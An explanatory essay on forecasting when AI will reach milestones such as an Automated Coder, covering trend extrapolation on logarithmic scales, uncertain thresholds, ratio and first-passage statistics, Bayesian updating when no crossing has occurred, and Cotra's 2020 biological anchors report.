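# Forecasting when AI will cross a capability threshold whose location is unknown

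## The problem: a measured trend and an unseen threshold

Trend extrapolation is one of the main ways of forecasting advanced AI. A forecaster picks a quantity that has grown steadily as AI systems improved, such as the computing power used to train them or the length of the tasks they can finish. The forecaster then extends the trend to estimate when it will reach the level at which they expect some milestone, such as the automation of programming, of AI research, or of nearly all human work. Past growth has been measured, but the level at which the milestone occurs is a guess because nobody has built a system that reached it, and guesses can differ by factors of thousands.

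A forecast from August 2026 has this structure in its simplest form. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and it concerns the arrival of an *Automated Coder*: AI for which a leading AI company would sooner lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, proposed a model with only three inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates for them were:

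- **Today's level.** AI makes programmers at AI companies 2 times as fast as they would be without it. This speed-up factor is the *uplift*.
- **The speed of the trend.** The gain, meaning uplift minus 1, doubles every 5 months.
- **The level at the milestone.** An Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20.

The rest is arithmetic. The gain stands at 1 and has to reach 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. (The group moved its forecasts forward in November 2026, after new evidence about the current pace of AI research.)

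Kokotajlo's data on today's level of uplift disagree. A study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic gave an average of 4. Anthropic's surveys also showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means the gain above 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was above the company's long-run trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further out of respect for colleagues who thought the true figure was longer.

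These measurements are rough. The gain from an uplift of 4 is 75 times the gain from an uplift of 1.04. That is more than six doublings, a wider span than from 2 to 20. A better study could narrow the range, since the programmers and the AI tools already exist. But no experiment in 2026 could have checked the figure of 20, or the median of 32 that the group's larger model gave. The group chose the lower figure because that model ignores the possibility that AI does some coding tasks less efficiently than people do.

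### Terms, and why the scales are logarithmic

The *scale* is the quantity whose trend a forecaster extends, which in the example is coding uplift. The *threshold* is the level on that scale at which the milestone would be reached, here 20. The *distance* is the gap between today's level and the threshold, counted in doublings or factors of ten. The *crossing date* is the date the trend reaches the threshold.

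A single number for the threshold doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is, so careful forecasters use a *threshold prior*, a probability distribution over where the threshold lies, held before anyone has observed it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the threshold lies below an uplift of 5, a 50% chance that it lies below 20 and a 90% chance that it lies below 80. Those three levels are the 10th, 50th (the median) and 90th *percentiles* of the prior. The range from the 10th to the 90th is the *80% interval*, which should contain the true value four times in five. From an uplift of 2, the ends of this interval are about 1.3 and 5.3 doublings away.

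In the August update, Eli Lifland's overall forecast for when AI will cross the Automated Coder threshold had a median of January 2030, a 10th percentile of June 2027 and a 90th percentile of October 2070. He assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The 80% interval spans 43 years, nearly all of them after the median.

Nearly all these forecasts use logarithmic scales, on which each doubling takes up the same space. The *time horizon*, the best-known scale of recent years, shows why. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with 50% probability. To measure it, METR's researchers time human experts on software tasks, run the AI on the same tasks, fit a curve for how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and find where the curve passes 50%.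 *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon at about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, released two and a half months later. That step is a little over one doubling on a logarithmic scale, but an ordinary scale would show it as seven hours, larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, and few people would describe the release that way.

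Steady percentage growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is easy to extend. METR (2026) put the doubling time of the time horizon since 2023 at about 131 days. Uncertainty in this field also tends to be multiplicative. Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. The forecast is lopsided in hours but almost even in ratios, since the 20th percentile is the median divided by about 1.6 and the 80th is the median multiplied by about 1.7. The ratios get much larger for thresholds. One range behind *AI 2027* ran from one month to 1,200 years, or about 14 doublings.

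Even the current time horizon is uncertain. The 95% interval around Cotra's 12-hour figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's task set had few tasks left that were hard enough to tell strong models apart. The growth rate is less uncertain than the current level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 131 days per doubling, that factor corresponds to about five months.

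Counting in doublings, however, assumes that one doubling is about as hard as another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that it failed over part of the range. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Future doublings may be harder or easier than past ones, and we cannot tell which from a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

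### Why nobody knows where the threshold lies

The simplest reason the threshold's location is unknown is that no one has observed a system at it. When METR (2026) examined Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Such a finding gives only a lower bound. If a system falls short of the milestone, the threshold is above that system's reading, but it could be one doubling above or ten.

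Another difficulty is that the scale is a proxy for the milestone. METR measures time horizons on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that are self-contained, clearly specified and can be scored automatically. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that even an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. Horizons vary greatly between fields, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR also bases task length on how long the work takes people new to the task, who need more time than a professional who already knows the project.

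Several results from November 2026 suggest that the gap between scale and milestone is large. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that led Epoch's index of general AI capability, met the group's standard for an employee. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks, including designing a new evaluation of AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, while progress on tasks with checkable answers remained exponential.

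Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the gap. At 80% success, the time horizons inferred from models' benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI had measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or almost two years at METR's pace. Part of the gap may arise because a researcher who knows the project finishes a task sooner than the newcomers whom METR times. That would not explain Naam's other finding, that the gap has been growing. Forecasters could allow for a constant gap, which would only shift the threshold by a fixed amount, but a growing gap means that progress on the benchmark overstates progress towards the milestone by more each year.

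The last reason is that there may be no single level to find. A milestone such as the automation of AI research covers many kinds of work, and AI may take them over at very different levels of general ability. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents handle 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (the running of trained models). The economic models of AI progress by Tom Davidson and by Epoch AI allow for this. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), they divide research into many tasks and estimate how much more *effective compute* (training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms) AI needs to go from doing 20% of the tasks to doing all of them. In these models, the threshold is the top of a range, and AI speeds up research, and therefore the trend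 itself, well before reaching it.

The milestone may also correspond to no finite time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to a stated percentage. An AI that did better than people at every length might have no such point, and its horizon would then be infinite. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* concludes from this that the trend should eventually "shoot to infinity", and so argues for *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If an Automated Coder requires an infinite horizon, an exponential trend never reaches it, while a superexponential one can within a few years. It is just as conceivable that an AI with an enormous horizon on tidy tasks would still lack the judgment the milestone requires, in which case no horizon would be enough.

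The AI Futures Project turned to uplift partly to escape this problem. Lifland and colleagues admit that it is unclear which time horizon matches an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They think the matching uplift is much less uncertain, which seems right because uplift measures something close to what the milestone is about. But current uplift is harder to measure than current time horizon. METR can test a new model on a fixed set of tasks, whereas estimates of today's uplift depend heavily on who is asked.

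### Which milestone

Four milestones recur in this literature.

- *Transformative AI* is AI with an effect on the world at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution.
- *Human-level machine intelligence*, which surveys usually call "high-level machine intelligence", means machines that outperform humans at every task.
- An *Automated Coder* is, as above, AI for which a leading AI company would sooner lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
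- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is AI for which a company would sooner lose all its human researchers than rely on the best human researchers in the world without AI. This is the wording of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, lightly paraphrased.

These definitions use different kinds of test. Transformative AI is defined by its consequences, so laws, investment and the speed of adoption all affect when it arrives. Human-level machine intelligence is defined by ability alone. The two company milestones depend on whether a company would rather keep only its AI or only its human staff. That makes them weaker than they sound, because a company could prefer its AI to its programmers and still get more done with both. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* had described an Automated Coder as able to replace a company's entire coding staff, which is a stricter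 condition if taken literally.

The threshold's location depends on the milestone chosen. A Superhuman AI Researcher needs what forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. A system could write all of a company's code without having much of this skill. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its target for an "automated AI researcher" is March 2028. A prediction of "automated AI research" for 2026 would therefore be right if it meant the intern but early if it meant the researcher.

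In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, two milestones that sound almost alike received median dates 69 years apart. As Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires the economy to put the machines to work.

Forecasters can settle a disagreement about what counts as the milestone by agreeing on a definition, but they would still be uncertain about the threshold. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine showing two forecasters the same finished system. They disagree about the milestone if they argue over whether the system counts, and about the threshold if they agree that it counts but had expected it at different levels of the scale. In early 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated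 Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This lowered the threshold by 1.6 doublings, which take six or seven months at the pace he assumed, without changing the milestone or the scale.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that different definitions explain some of the disagreement about timelines, but that a substantial part remains even among people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data. In the August forecast, for example, three forecasters used the same definition and model, but their medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Some of that spread comes from different views on the speed of the trend. Their 90th percentiles were much further apart: April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Brendan Halstead and October 2070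 for Lifland.

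## How uncertainty about the threshold becomes uncertainty about the date

Let θ be the threshold, x today's level and b the speed of the trend, with θ and x in doublings and b in doublings per year. If the trend stays a straight line on the logarithmic scale, the crossing date is T years away, where

T = (θ − x)/b.

(If growth is superexponential, b rises along the way and this formula overstates the wait.)

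A forecaster knows none of the three inputs exactly. Write μ for the mean of the threshold prior, and σθ, σx and σb for the standard deviations of the threshold, the level and the speed. Moving θ or x by one doubling moves the date by 1/b years. Moving b by one doubling per year moves it by about (μ − x)/b² years. If the three errors are independent, their effects add up in squares, which gives an approximate variance for the date:

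Var(T) ≈ (σθ² + σx²)/b² + (μ − x)²σb²/b⁴.

Suppose the threshold prior has a mean 10 doublings above today's level and a standard deviation of 4 doublings, and the trend runs at METR's pace of about 2.8 doublings a year, with an assumed standard deviation of 20%. The central estimate for the crossing is then 3.6 years from now. The 95% interval around Cotra's 12-hour figure gives today's level a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. The threshold contributes 2.0 squared years to the variance of the date, the speed 0.5 and today's level 0.1. The date therefore has a standard deviation of 1.6 years, and more than three-quarters of its variance comes from the threshold. Measuring today's time horizon perfectly would reduce the date's standard deviation by less than two weeks.

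On the uplift scale, better measurement would help much more. Estimates of today's uplift span over six doublings, so σx there could rival σθ.

Uncertainty about the threshold matters more than uncertainty about the speed when σθ, as a fraction of the distance, is larger than σb as a fraction of the speed. In the example, those fractions are 40% and 20%. With the same σθ of 4, they would be equal at a distance of 20 doublings, and beyond that the speed would matter more. So the more distant a milestone is, the more its forecast depends on the trend's speed rather than on where the threshold is.

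### An uncertain speed and the long late tail

Because the speed is in the denominator, a slower trend delays the crossing by more than an equally faster trend brings it forward. The variance formula doesn't show this asymmetry. If the threshold is exactly 10 doublings away and the speed has a standard deviation of 30%, a trend two standard deviations faster than expected crosses after 2.2 years, 1.3 years early. A trend two standard deviations slower crosses after 8.9 years, more than 5 years late.

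Statisticians call this estimating a ratio. Between 1932 and 1954, Fieller worked out the exact solution for normally distributed estimates, and von Luxburg and Franz (2007) show how to picture it in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*. The estimated speed and distance are plotted as a point, with speed on the horizontal axis and distance on the vertical axis, and an ellipse around the point shows the uncertainty. The ratio of distance to speed is the slope of the line from the origin to the point. The confidence set contains the slopes of all the lines through the origin that intersect the ellipse.

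If the ellipse does not touch the vertical axis, where the speed is zero, the set is an ordinary interval. If it overlaps the axis, the set has no upper limit, and if it covers the origin, the set contains every number. Unbounded intervals are unavoidable because, as von Luxburg and Franz point out, any method that cannot produce them may fall short of its stated confidence level by an arbitrary amount.

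A threshold prior is a judgment and has no sample behind it, so "confidence set" is not quite the right term for a forecast. The algebra carries over all the same. If the forecaster's distributions for θ, x and b are normal and independent, the chance that the trend is still below the threshold after t years is

Φ( (μ − x − bt) / √(σθ² + σx² + t²σb²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the example's 20% uncertainty about speed, the 95% interval for the crossing date runs from 0.7 to 7.8 years. Doubling that uncertainty to 40% barely moves the early end but pushes the late end to 18 years. Above 51% there is no late end, because the 95% range for the speed then includes zero.

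The average crossing date may therefore not exist. Von Luxburg and Franz note that the ratio of two normally distributed quantities has no expected value, since denominators near zero produce values too large to average. The median and other percentiles are still well defined, so they are better to report. Lifland's August forecast has a similar long tail of late dates, although a wide prior on the threshold can produce the same shape.

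A forecaster can avoid infinite dates by putting the distribution on the doubling time and allowing only positive, finite values, but this assumes that the trend never stops. Someone who thinks a shortage of chips or money could halt progress for decades should give that possibility its own probability.

### A trend that moves in jumps

Even a forecaster who knew the average speed exactly could not name the date, because progress is uneven. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured how much this unevenness affects forecasts, using the costs of 53 technologies. They modeled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's change is a fixed average amount plus a random shock that later years do not undo. Starting from past dates, they used five years of changes to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, then compared over 6,000 such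 forecasts with the actual costs.

In their basic model, the squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m years of data, grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m.

The τ term comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated speed. With five years of data, the two terms are equal for a forecast five years ahead. At ten years ahead, the error in speed contributes twice as much as the shocks. Shocks in the data also appeared to persist from one year to the next, which makes the forecast errors larger.

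The sample makes trend extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. AI forecasters select in a similar way when they choose a scale because it has risen steadily.

Technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically. The natural logarithm of transistor cost fell by 0.50 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.24. For DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample, it fell by 0.84 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.83. Across all 53 technologies, the standard deviation was about three-quarters of the rate of improvement. If the same ratio held for time horizons, a typical yearly shock would be about 2.1 doublings. That is a long extrapolation, since METR's trend is more than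 twice as fast as DNA sequencing's and measures ability instead of cost.

To turn shocks into dates, statisticians use *first-passage* models, in which the event happens the first time a fluctuating path touches a boundary. This suits AI milestones well: once one system has reached the threshold, it doesn't matter if the next release falls short. For a random walk in continuous time with steady drift towards a fixed threshold, the crossing time has an *inverse Gaussian* distribution, which is skewed towards late dates. Its mean is (μ − x)/b, the same as without shocks, and its variance is

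(μ − x)s²/b³,

where s is the standard deviation of a year's shock. In the example, shocks of 1 doubling a year add 0.5 squared years to the variance, about as much as the uncertain speed. Shocks of 2.1 doublings add 2.0, as much as the threshold prior.

Lee and Whitmore's *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (2006) reviews applications of these models, from hospital stays to labor disputes. In the labor example, the distance between the positions of management and labor drifts towards zero, and the strike ends when it reaches zero. The paper also covers moving boundaries, which matter for AI. If the gap that Naam found between benchmarks and real work grows by g doublings a year, the threshold on the benchmark scale moves away at that rate, and the trend approaches it at only b − g doublings a year. With g at 1, a wait of 3.6 years becomes 5.6.

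If g is larger than b, the trend tends to fall further behind the threshold and may never cross it. A run of lucky shocks could still carry it across, with probability exp(−2(μ − x)(g − b)/s²). For a threshold 10 doublings away that recedes half a doubling a year faster than the trend advances, this probability is about 10% with yearly shocks of 2.1 doublings and almost zero with yearly shocks of 1 doubling.

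### How engineers treat uncertain thresholds

Reliability engineers have long studied the same problem, with wear in place of capability. Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models*, define the failure time as the first moment when a product's degradation reaches a set level. In one example, 15 lasers need increasing current to give the same light, and a laser fails when its current has risen by 10%. Each laser degrades along its own straight line, so its failure time, like T, is the remaining distance divided by the slope. Clark and colleagues warn that applying different thresholds to the same degradation paths can produce failure times with "wildly different properties".

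The 10% level was chosen by convention. Where such a level exists, the simplest method is to extend the best estimate of the path and read off when it crosses that level. *From Winding-Fault Geometry to Reliability* (2026) describes this method for short circuits in the windings of electric motors, along with two weaknesses. The method does not account for uncertainty in the future path, and if the path does not reach the critical level within the forecast window, the engineer learns only that failure comes later.

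Many machines have no agreed level of wear that counts as failure, because they simply break. In NASA's simulations of aircraft engines, according to *Remaining useful life prediction based on a joint model*, each engine fails at a different degree of degradation, so a forecast with one fixed threshold can be too long or too short. In such cases, engineers treat the threshold as random. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Remaining useful life estimation based on Wiener degradation processes*, gave the threshold a normal distribution cut off at one end, combined it with a randomly fluctuating degradation path, and derived an exact formula for the remaining life. In their numerical examples, forecasts became more accurate when they updated the threshold's distribution as data came in, including incomplete data on where units fail. *Time to failure estimation based on degradation model with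 random failure threshold* also treats both the rate of wear and the threshold as uncertain, and tests the method on a simulated aircraft actuator.

Another approach replaces the threshold with a *hazard*, the rate at which units that still work are failing. In *Joint Modeling of Degradation and Lifetime Data for RUL Prediction*, wear raises the hazard. *Prediction of hard failures with stochastic degradation signals* (2018) similarly combines a fluctuating degradation path with a hazard model. For AI, each further doubling would bring some chance of reaching the milestone, and that chance would rise with the capability level. This model may be more natural for milestones such as the automation of research, which seem to have no single threshold.

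AI forecasters can use the same equations as engineers who model random failure thresholds. Engineers, however, have usually seen other units fail and can estimate the threshold's distribution from them. AI forecasters have no such cases, so they have to base their prior for the threshold on argument and analogy.

### Updating when nothing has happened

An engineer who inspects a worn part and finds it working learns that its threshold is above its present wear. In the same way, if AI reaches level x and the milestone has not occurred, the forecaster can rule out every threshold below x. The update is to cut off the prior at x and divide what is left by its total probability, so that it sums to 1 again. If f is the prior density and F(x) the prior probability of a threshold below x, then for thresholds above x the new density is

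f(θ)/(1 − F(x)).

Suppose the threshold has the normal prior with a mean of 10 doublings and a standard deviation of 4, and AI advances 5 doublings without crossing it. The prior gave an 11% chance that the threshold was below 5. Ruling out those values raises the mean from 10 to 10.8, so the expected remaining distance is 5.8 doublings, not the 5 that simple subtraction would give. At 2.8 doublings a year, the expected date is now about three and a half months later, even though AI advanced at exactly the forecast rate.

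The chance that the next doubling crosses the threshold has risen sharply, even though the forecast date has slipped. It was 0.6% before the first doubling, and it is 6% after 5 doublings without a crossing and 20% after 10.

How fast the expected distance shrinks depends on the shape of the prior. The table compares four priors on the logarithmic scale, all with a mean of 10 doublings.

| Prior | At the start | After 5 doublings | After 10 | After 15 |
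|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 3.1 to 16.9 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Normal, standard deviation 4 | 10 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Exponential | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Heavy-tailed | 10 | 12.5 | 15 | 17.5 |

*Expected remaining distance, in doublings, if no crossing has occurred.*

The uniform prior in the table has the same standard deviation as the normal one, but its expected distance eventually shrinks faster because it has a hard upper limit. A normal prior has no limit, but its tail is thin enough that the expected distance never grows. *Learning-Augmented Ski Rental with Discrete Distributions* (2025) gives the general reason, in a study of when a skier who does not know the season's length should stop renting skis and buy them. Any distribution whose log density curves downwards everywhere, as a normal distribution's does, has a hazard that never falls, and so an expected distance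 that never grows.

The exponential prior has a constant hazard. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007), which uses its discrete version to model sudden changes in a stream of data, calls such a process memoryless. A forecaster with this prior who expected the threshold to be 10 doublings away still expects it to be 10 doublings away after any amount of progress that hasn't reached it.

The table's heavy-tailed prior gives a probability of (1 + z/20)⁻³ that the threshold is more than z doublings away. Each doubling without a crossing adds half a doubling to the expected remaining distance, because it is evidence that the threshold is in the long tail. Laplace's rule of succession, which Tom Davidson used for a forecast based on the history of AI research, behaves similarly when applied to years or other trials.

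Two people can start with the same mean, watch the same trend, and correctly update in opposite directions because they assign different probabilities to a very distant threshold. Data from below the threshold cannot quickly settle that disagreement.

Cutting off the prior also discards information, because it leaves the relative chances of thresholds at 12 and 18 doublings unchanged whatever present systems look like. In practice, a forecaster can also see how those systems fall short of the milestone. A system that does nearly all of a researcher's work badly is different evidence from one that does most of it well and fails on a single skill. A forecaster who can estimate how likely each observation would be under a near or a distant threshold should use those estimates too, though they are hard to make before anyone has seen a threshold crossed.

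### Several anchors at once

The normal prior gave a chance of about one in ten that 15 doublings would pass without a crossing. If that happened, most people would suspect that the prior was wrong rather than confidently expect the milestone within the next two doublings. A forecaster can allow for this possibility from the start by using a *mixture*, a weighted average of several priors, each based on a different anchor. The 2020 biological anchors report, for instance, assigned weights to several comparisons with brains and evolution.

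When the trend reaches x without a crossing, each anchor's prior is cut off at x as before, and the weights change as well. The new weight of an anchor is its old weight multiplied by the chance it gave to a threshold above x, with all the weights then rescaled to sum to 1:

new wᵢ = wᵢSᵢ(x) / Σⱼ wⱼSⱼ(x),

where Sᵢ(x) is the chance of surviving to x under anchor i.

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two anchors for the threshold's distance. The near anchor is a normal distribution with a mean of 5 doublings and a standard deviation of 2, and the far anchor is normal with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 4. The expected distance is therefore 10 doublings. The near anchor implies a 50% chance of no crossing in the first 5 doublings, and the far anchor implies 99%. If none occurs, the near anchor's weight falls from a half to about a third, and the expected remaining distance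 falls only to 7.2 doublings. It is still about 7.2 after 7 doublings without a crossing, because the shift of weight towards the far anchor offsets the two doublings of progress.

For a while the mixture behaves almost like the memoryless prior, even though neither anchor has a heavy tail. The plateau ends once the near anchor has lost most of its weight. After 8 doublings the near anchor's weight is 7%, and from then on the forecast is close to that of the far anchor alone.

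The reweighting is reliable only if the anchors' spreads are well chosen. If the near anchor's standard deviation had been 4 instead of 2, it would have lost weight much more slowly. A narrow anchor concentrates its probability around one value, so it loses weight quickly once the trend passes that value without the capability appearing. That is appropriate if the forecaster was really that confident, but forecasters who add narrow anchors casually will find that a few doublings eliminate hypotheses they still think plausible.

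### If a crossing could go unnoticed

All of this assumes that a crossing would be obvious, which might not be true for some AI milestones. For example, an Automated Coder is defined by a choice that no company has to make. A model may also have an ability for months before its users learn how to use it.

Let q be the chance that people would have noticed a crossing if one had already occurred. The probability that the threshold lies below today's level, given that nobody has noticed a crossing, is

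(1 − q)F(x) / ( (1 − q)F(x) + 1 − F(x) ).

In the normal example, if no crossing has been detected after 5 doublings, the probability that the threshold has already been crossed is 1% when q, the chance of detecting a crossing, is 90%, and nearly 6% when q is 50%. After 10 doublings, these probabilities are 9% and 33%. Weak detection matters most when the trend has passed much of the prior probability for the threshold's location.

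A single q is crude, since people are more likely to have noticed an old crossing than a recent one. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) addresses this with a model of disasters such as the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, where warming may pass the critical point long before anyone can tell. Earlier economic models with unknown thresholds assumed instant detection, so an uneventful past proved the present level safe. In Liski and Salanié's model, the consequence follows the crossing after a random delay, so each possible threshold below the highest level reached keeps some of its original probability, which decays exponentially with the time since the trend passed that threshold. They add up what is left for these thresholds and call its share of all the remaining probability the *legacy* of the past.

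If people notice a crossing after six months on average, the legacy in the example is about 4.5% after 5 doublings at METR's pace. If the trend had covered the same 5 doublings twice as fast, the legacy would be about 6%, because more of the progress would be recent. If AI stopped improving after the 5 doublings at METR's pace and nobody saw a sign of a crossing for a year, the legacy would fall from 4.5% to 0.6%.

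Waiting does not help if detection depends on tests that stay the same. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model evaluations that can miss an ability but never report one that the system lacks. The highest level that the tests find is therefore a lower bound. If a system has passed a threshold at level y* and now stands at y, the chance that the tests reveal this is

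1 − exp(−R),

where R is the total sensitivity of the tests between y* and y. At the moment of crossing the chance is zero, and it grows only as the system moves further past the threshold. With a sensitivity of 0.5 per doubling, AI has to overshoot by 1.4 doublings before the tests have an even chance of showing it, which takes about half a year at METR's pace. Bova and colleagues also show how gaps in the tests at high levels of ability lengthen this lag. Closing them requires someone to build harder tests before they seem necessary.

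Repeated tests may also fail for the same reason, as happened in the search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. Ships spent a month listening for the beacons on its two flight recorders and heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues later estimated for the French investigators where the wreck was likely to be, as they describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014). They combined three scenarios and ruled out anywhere farther than the plane could have flown. They then lowered the probability of each place already searched, and lowered it more where the search would have been more likely to find the wreck if it were there.

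The chance of detecting the beacons depended on whether the two would fail independently or together. A ship passing close enough had a 92% chance of hearing at least one if they failed independently, and 72% if they failed together. Stone and colleagues settled on 77%, but they had doubts about the beacons, so they made a second map that assumed both had failed. Searchers found the wreck in April 2011, after a week of searching, in a high-probability area of that second map. Ships had covered the spot thoroughly in 2009. Stone and colleagues wrote that, in hindsight, it would have been better to estimate the wreck's position and the failure of the beacons jointly.

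Suppose AI evaluations would catch a crossing 90% of the time if they work as intended, but there is a 30% chance that a shared flaw prevents them all from detecting one. The chance of missing a crossing is then 37% rather than 10%. In the normal example, if the evaluations have detected no crossing, the probability that AI has already passed the threshold is 4% after 5 doublings and 27% after 10. A forecaster who ignored the possible flaw would estimate 1% and 9%.

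## The 2020 biological anchors report

The best-known attempt to place a threshold by analogy is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) and when someone could afford it. Her scale is training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, and her threshold is the number of operations needed to train a transformative model, a single system whose copies would together amount to transformative AI.

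Nobody had trained such a model, but nature had produced brains that could start an industrial revolution, so Cotra treated the brain as proof that some finite amount of computation is enough. "The computation it took to make a human brain" could mean what one brain does while growing up, or what every nervous system has done since the first animals with neurons. Cotra worked out six versions, gave each a probability distribution and a weight, and combined them into a mixture.

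Because better algorithms lower the requirement every year, Cotra's scale is really effective compute, with the algorithms of 2020 as the baseline.

### From a brain to a training run

Three of the six anchors, with 65% of the weight, start from the number of operations a brain performs per second. Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁵ drew on a companion report in which Joe Carlsmith estimated that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing 0.1 to 2 times a second. She guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as many operations, 10¹⁶, to allow for its design being less sophisticated than the brain's. She counted these operations per *subjective second*, the time in which a model takes in as much data as a person does in a second, which for text is three or four words.

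A larger network has more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and needs more examples to set them. Cotra's formula is

training compute = F × H × K × Pᵅ,

where F is operations per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, K × Pᵅ is the number of training examples, and H is the length of each example in subjective seconds. At about 30 operations a second per parameter, a model running at 10¹⁶ has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. One of Cotra's worked examples uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, which would give this model 6.5 × 10¹⁴ training examples. If each lasts nine hours, training takes about 2 × 10³⁵ operations. With probability distributions in place of single values, Cotra's median for this case was 3 × 10³⁴.

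Cotra called H the *effective horizon length*, which is unrelated to METR's time horizon. It is roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. About a second is enough for predicting the next word, but a change in the ability to learn an unfamiliar profession might take months to show. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and since H multiplies the whole product, it was her largest source of uncertainty.

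Cotra argued for a long horizon because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Standard training methods are far less efficient. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of human reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job. Evolution probably gave animals their ability to learn by selecting over whole generations, so training a model to have that ability might require examples lasting months or years.

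People can also shorten the horizon by rewarding a model for steps they expect to help later, as adults do with children's homework, or by breaking long decisions into short pieces of reasoning. Skills learned over minutes may also carry over to days. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota beat professionals in games of about 20 minutes, although it was trained with a horizon of only about 2 minutes.

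Most real tasks mix short and long skills, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's toy models, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, if it is 20%. She had no measurements with which to choose between them, so she split the range into three anchors.

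### The six anchors and their weights

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one person's learning up to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-sized model, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Brain-sized model, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
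| Long-horizon network | Brain-sized model, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

*Compute to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms.*

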